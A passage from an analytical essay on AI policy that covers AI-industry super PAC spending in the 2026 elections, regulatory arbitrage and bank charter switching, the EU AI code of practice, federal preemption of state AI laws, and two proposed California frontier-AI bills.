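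If that was the plan, it became harder to carry out as the public grew angrier about data centres and jobs, and the networks retreated from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats over the whole cycle, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

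Both networks could still claim strong records. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

Such win rates are misleading because a super PAC chooses its races. A super PAC that backs 90 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning and ten who each have a 40% chance can expect about 93 winners out of 100, even if its money changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers.

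Looking only at close races is fairer, but it still doesn't measure the effect of the spending. A super PAC may enter a race because its candidate is in trouble, and the candidate may then lose by less than they would have without its help. A proper test would compare similar candidates with and without the super PAC's support, which is difficult with so few close races.

Donors may also want access to lawmakers. A candidate in a safe seat doesn't need the money but may take the donor's call the following year. Votes on AI bills in the next Congress will be better evidence of what the $79 million bought than the election results. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

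## Moving to another regulator or removing one

A developer that can't get a rule weakened may still be able to avoid it. It can move the regulated work elsewhere, keep a product out of the market, decline a voluntary code, or ask a higher level of government to override a lower one's rules. Regulatory arbitrage means moving work to a place with lighter rules while still serving the same customers.

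Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, it usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has courts, police and staff.
2. Each company decides whether to comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the work.
3. The government either accepts the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

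Google evaded European copyright law this way with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where the law has a "fair use" defence, and Europeans could still use the service. Governments sometimes respond by extending their laws abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

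Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in a country, before the cost of complying with a new rule, and moving the regulated work abroad would cost $10 million a year. If the company moves and the government then extends the law to cover work done abroad, the company has to comply anyway or leave the market.

| Cost of complying | Government's response if the company moves | Company's best choice | Yearly profit |
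|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Either | Complies | $92 million |
| $30 million | Accepts it | Moves the work | $90 million |
| $30 million | Extends its law | Complies | $70 million |
| $120 million | Accepts it | Moves the work | $90 million |
| $120 million | Extends its law | Leaves the market | $0 |

In the third row, moving would leave the company paying for both the move and compliance, and earning only $60 million. It therefore complies from the start, and the government never has to extend its law. If the company is unsure how the government will respond, moving is more profitable only when the chance of an extension is below two-thirds. A government that expects widespread evasion, and doesn't think it's worth fighting, may decide not to regulate at all.

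Software is much easier to move than a factory, so AI developers will probably be tempted to move to avoid regulation. The European Union has applied its AI Act to foreign developers from the start, but Lancieri and colleagues point out a remaining gap. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law may not cover training elsewhere, so developers have a reason to train outside Europe.

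Another gap is that the EU's main leverage over a foreign developer, access to its market, matters less for a model the developer uses only internally. Such a model could still break into European computers.

### When rules weaken and when strict ones spread

A government has the strongest reason to weaken a rule when companies can move easily, when it would gain jobs and taxes from them, and when other countries would bear most of the harm. Suppose relaxed safety rules would bring a country $100 million a year from a developer that moved there, but add $500 million a year in expected harm worldwide. If 4% of the harm falls on the host country, it gains a net $80 million a year and everyone else loses $480 million.

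In an older example from *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (Rosen, 2001), Britain did not control the sulphur from its power stations for many years because the wind carried most of it to continental Europe. Competition for companies can also spread weak rules. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and how Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Once every country makes the same offer, companies have little reason to move, and all the countries are left with weaker rules.

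Competition between governments can work well when the harm from lenient rules stays local. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can then choose the place whose taxes and services suit them best. This defence of competition is weak for laws on frontier AI, because a catastrophe caused by an AI model would not stay in the place that chose the lenient rule.

A strict rule can spread too, through what scholars call the Brussels effect. This requires a large market that companies don't want to leave, a government able to enforce the rule, and a product that is expensive to make in several versions. Other governments must also let companies follow the stricter rule. After the EU required USB-C charging, Apple put USB-C ports on new iPhones everywhere, although it could have kept the old connector elsewhere.

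Suppose extending a European safety measure to the rest of the world would cost a developer $60 million a year, while keeping a separate European version would cost $80 million. The developer would save money by applying the measure everywhere. Extending safety tests may cost almost nothing extra, because the model tested for Europe is the same one the developer offers elsewhere. Duties about the model itself should therefore spread more easily than duties about the service around it, such as labeling AI-generated pictures.

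Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe's AI rules will spread this way, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and want their own rules. They expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. Their forecast may be too pessimistic about testing, since American governments have little reason to stop a developer from testing more than they require.

### Banks that chose their regulator

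American banks can choose their main federal regulator, which makes them a good test of whether regulators compete by being lenient. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises other state-chartered banks.

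Regulators that charge fees have a reason to want more banks. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen (2003) nevertheless found that competition among these regulators had benefits. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) then examined 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003. Banks' yearly profit rose by 0.09% of assets between the year before the switch and five years after it, about a tenth of their average profit. Their capital cushion shrank by about 5%, but they were no more likely to fail. The rise in profit suggests that regulators were not attracting banks by ignoring danger, since banks that switched for that reason should have taken more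 risk without earning more. The main comparison left out banks that had just merged, since a merger can force a switch and disrupt profits for years.

The gains appeared only from 1992. Some banks probably moved to a regulator that better understood their new business. Others may have been escaping examiners who wanted what Rosen calls a "quiet life" and discouraged any change that made more work for them. Regulators take the blame for a failure but get little credit for allowing a useful new product, so a single regulator can be too cautious.

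*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) is less reassuring. It compared banks that moved between national and state charters with banks that stayed. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks with the same rating, a third of those that stayed got a better one, compared with half of those that switched.

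Rezende found that switching regulators improved banks' ratings, even after accounting for the possibility that safer banks found it easier to switch. The study did this by using differences in regulators' fees, which give some banks a reason to move that is unrelated to their safety. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating.

Rosen and Rezende may both be right. Rosen's results suggest that switching regulators didn't usually make a bank more dangerous, and Rezende's suggest that it made the bank look safer than it was. An inflated rating does little harm at a sound bank, but it can delay action at one that is about to fail. Colonial Bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to lower the bank's rating, and failed the following year.

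Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, made the best-known switch. It applied on 6 December 2006 to move to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks, and the OTS approved it on 5 March 2007, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). Countrywide said it wanted one regulator specialising in housing instead of separate regulators for the bank and its parent company.

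In internal papers, Countrywide gave other reasons. The FCIC's *All In*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the financial crisis, quotes a briefing paper that called OTS regulation of parent companies "not as intrusive" as the Federal Reserve's. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that "pay options" troubled the Federal Reserve but not the OTS. These mortgages, a major source of Countrywide's profits, let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. The OTS had courted the company as part of an "outreach effort". According to ProPublica, a former Countrywide executive said the agency would be "more lenient", including on whether loan officers could help choose house appraisers.

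Countrywide nearly collapsed later in 2007, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. The move can't have caused most of its bad loans, because Countrywide had made many of them under its previous regulators. The case shows why a company in trouble might want to switch, but gives little evidence of how switching affected Countrywide. The Cato Institute adds that Britain had a single bank supervisor and still had a crisis, in which the lender Northern Rock failed. A crisis can therefore happen without competition between regulators, though such competition could still have made the American one worse.

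The rules for switching regulators were flawed because the old regulator, which knew the bank best, couldn't block its departure, and the new one would lose the bank's fees if it refused. In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and made switching harder.

Rosen's average is also a poor guide to an industry with a few very large companies. If 999 switches each benefit the public by $1 million and the thousandth costs it $10 billion, most switches are benign but the public loses about $9 billion overall. With only five or so frontier developers, there would be few benign moves to offset a harmful one.

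### Europe's voluntary code

AI developers can't choose their regulator as banks do, but the EU let them choose how to show that they comply. In July 2025 it published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed reported that xAI signed the safety and security chapter but criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list.

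An updated copy of the European Commission's list of signatories still omits Meta and shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt either company from the AI Act. Meta must show in some other way that it meets all its duties, and xAI must do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

The value of signing depends on enforcement. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Suppose following the code costs a company $20 million a year and its own approach costs $12 million. In the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules, so declining would have saved $8 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August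 2026. If declining now adds $5 million in legal work and four percentage points to the chance of a $150 million fine, the expected cost of the company's own approach rises to $23 million, and it should sign.

However, signing has not spared companies from questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the whole code. The Commission's willingness to question signatories is reassuring, but it may make other companies wonder what they would gain by signing.

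### Keeping products out of Europe

A company can also withhold a product. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's and Meta's decisions not to release their latest AI models in Europe, with complaints about the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Both companies objected to European technology and privacy rules more broadly, so these cases don't isolate the effect of the AI Act. In 2025 Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones, and Meta launched its assistant in Europe.

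A company may delay a release like this because its lawyers need more time, or as a threat to get the rule changed. The threat is expensive to carry out when products age quickly. If a model sells steadily for eight months before a better one replaces it, a two-month delay in Europe costs a quarter of the model's European revenue. A developer that earns a lot in Europe can therefore threaten a short delay more convincingly than a permanent departure.

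European governments have still made concessions on other AI rules. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Companies had argued that strict rules would hold Europe back in a global race, but technical standards were also late, so lobbying may not fully explain the delay. The duties for the most powerful models took effect on schedule.

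### Asking Washington to remove the states

An American developer can't escape state laws by moving its headquarters if it still wants customers in those states. Federal preemption could free it from all those laws at once while letting it keep its customers.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The president then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 and asked Congress for a single national standard in March 2026 (Koonin, *Regulating AI Development*, 2026).

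The December order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to convince judges. It can argue that a law conflicts with existing federal rules or that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made the second argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

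A lawsuit can discourage a state even if the state would probably win, because defending a law takes money and years of work. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband funding. But Illinois enacted its frontier law about seven months later, so the threat didn't stop every state.

Congress could do much more by overriding state laws. For three years after enactment, the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft on licensed verifiers, would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

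If the word "specifically" remains, California could probably still sue developers under general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, as it has sued OpenAI, but its power to require safety frameworks would be at much greater risk.

If the draft became law in mid-2027, its three-year preemption would run until mid-2030. Illinois's first required audits are due in 2028, so preemption could stop them before anyone learned whether they worked.

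### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

A federal minimum lets states set stricter rules than federal law does, while a federal maximum prevents them from doing so. Suppose we score safety rules from 0 to 10 for strictness, and a state wants a 5.

| Federal standard | What developers must meet if it is a minimum | What they must meet if it is a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
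| 0 | 5 | 0 |

The choice matters only when the federal standard is weaker than the state's. A developer's offer to support a strict federal law in return for preemption may be fair, but the public needs to see the law first.

Financial regulation offers a warning about the bottom row. In 1996 Congress barred states from overseeing private sales of securities to large investors. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission had already exempted many of these sales from its registration rules, so neither level of government reviewed them beforehand. The market later filled with complicated bundles of mortgage debt that did great damage in 2008. A Texas securities official told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the law had kept states from taking preventive action. State officials have an interest in saying this, and states might have missed the danger even if they had kept the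 power to act.

Some arrangements fall between a federal minimum and a federal maximum. For decades, federal law let California set stricter pollution standards for new cars, with federal permission, and let other states copy them, so carmakers faced at most two sets of standards. A similar rule for AI would allow some experimentation without exposing developers to fifty different laws.

### One national rule or several layers

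According to Lancieri and colleagues, a company facing different rules has to work out what each law requires, may have to make several versions of its product, and may lose the benefits of having all its users on one system.

For frontier developers in the United States, the main cost of having separate state laws so far is probably duplicated legal work. Suppose all 50 states passed their own frontier laws and each cost a developer $200,000 a year in legal work and filings. The total of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. Conflicting requirements would be much worse. A developer can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and California's 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours. But if one state required it to keep every conversation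 for safety investigators and another required it to delete them, it would need separate systems or would have to leave one of the states.

Expertise is probably the best argument for a national regulator. Suppose the country has 50 people who can properly evaluate a frontier model, and ten major models to examine each year. A national agency that hired all 50 people could assign five to each model. If five states hired ten people each and every state examined all ten models, each state could assign only one person per model. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency can't easily get. And a national legislature answers to all Americans, while California's laws affect people in other states who can't vote there.

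States, on the other hand, can try different methods and learn from one another. They also provide insurance against federal inaction. Suppose an unsafe release has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and an active overseer would prevent half of such disasters, which makes it worth $250 million a year. If state layers cost five developers $10 million each a year, they are worth having once the chance of federal inaction exceeds 20%.

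That chance doesn't look small. The administration cancelled its predecessor's AI order in January 2025, put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and settled for a voluntary accord that September. Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier safety. White (2026) writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that states are stepping in because Congress seems unable to compromise.

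State regulation insures against federal neglect only if the states do their job, and state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. But a state law that nobody enforces can still require documents and protect whistleblowers, which would help a later federal regulator. On present evidence, a federal minimum with shared filings and a national testing body looks better than a federal maximum, because it would keep most of the benefit of national expertise without depending on continued federal attention.

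Koonin objects that neither level of government can control what AI the world develops, because knowledge and computing power are available in many countries and inspectors have little to look for. Domestic rules can only make companies within their reach more open and accountable. The objection is a good reason not to expect a state law to stop foreign developers, but most leading developers are American, and what they do with their own models is dangerous enough to justify regulation.

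### California's next bills

California legislators introduced two bills in December 2026 that go much further than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both.

| | AB 1, the ASSURE Act | SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and address severe threats before a model's internal use or release | Publish monthly reports on how the company divides its computing power among safety, research and customers |
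| Who checks | Evaluators assigned by the state | Independent verifiers |
| What the Office of Emergency Services could do | Suspend a model's training, use or release | Limit computing power for frontier research, delay internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share for reducing risk |

AB 1 would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, which was one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment. It would also give an American state a standing power to stop a model, so a violation could cost a developer far more than $1 million. Both bills cover models that a company uses only internally, including those that might help build their successors. Newsweek quotes Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, who thinks fully self-improving AI could possibly begin in 2027.

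SB 27 would give developers the strongest reason yet to move work or seek preemption. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research and the state makes it cut that by a tenth. If the lost research was worth at least what it cost, avoiding the limit for three years would be worth at least $3 billion. A $100 million campaign for federal preemption would then pay off if it raised the chance of success by more than 3.3 percentage points. A developer might also relabel ordinary research as safety work, since many experiments serve both purposes, and the verifiers would have to decide which experiments count as safety work.

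The bill could also be harder to defend in court than SB 53. The pork in the 2023 case was sold in California, but a developer might train and use a research model entirely on computers in Texas. The Justice Department could argue that California was regulating business in another state. California could reply that the people directing the work are in San Francisco, but that argument would give the company a reason to move them.

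California's new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, a day after the new Congress. The bills may affect federal law even if they never pass. A developer that expects Congress to do nothing has little reason to accept federal inspections, but one that fears SB 27 might accept them in exchange for preemption. California's threat to write its own rule would then have led to a stricter national one, but whether the public gained would depend on how strictly the federal government enforced it.
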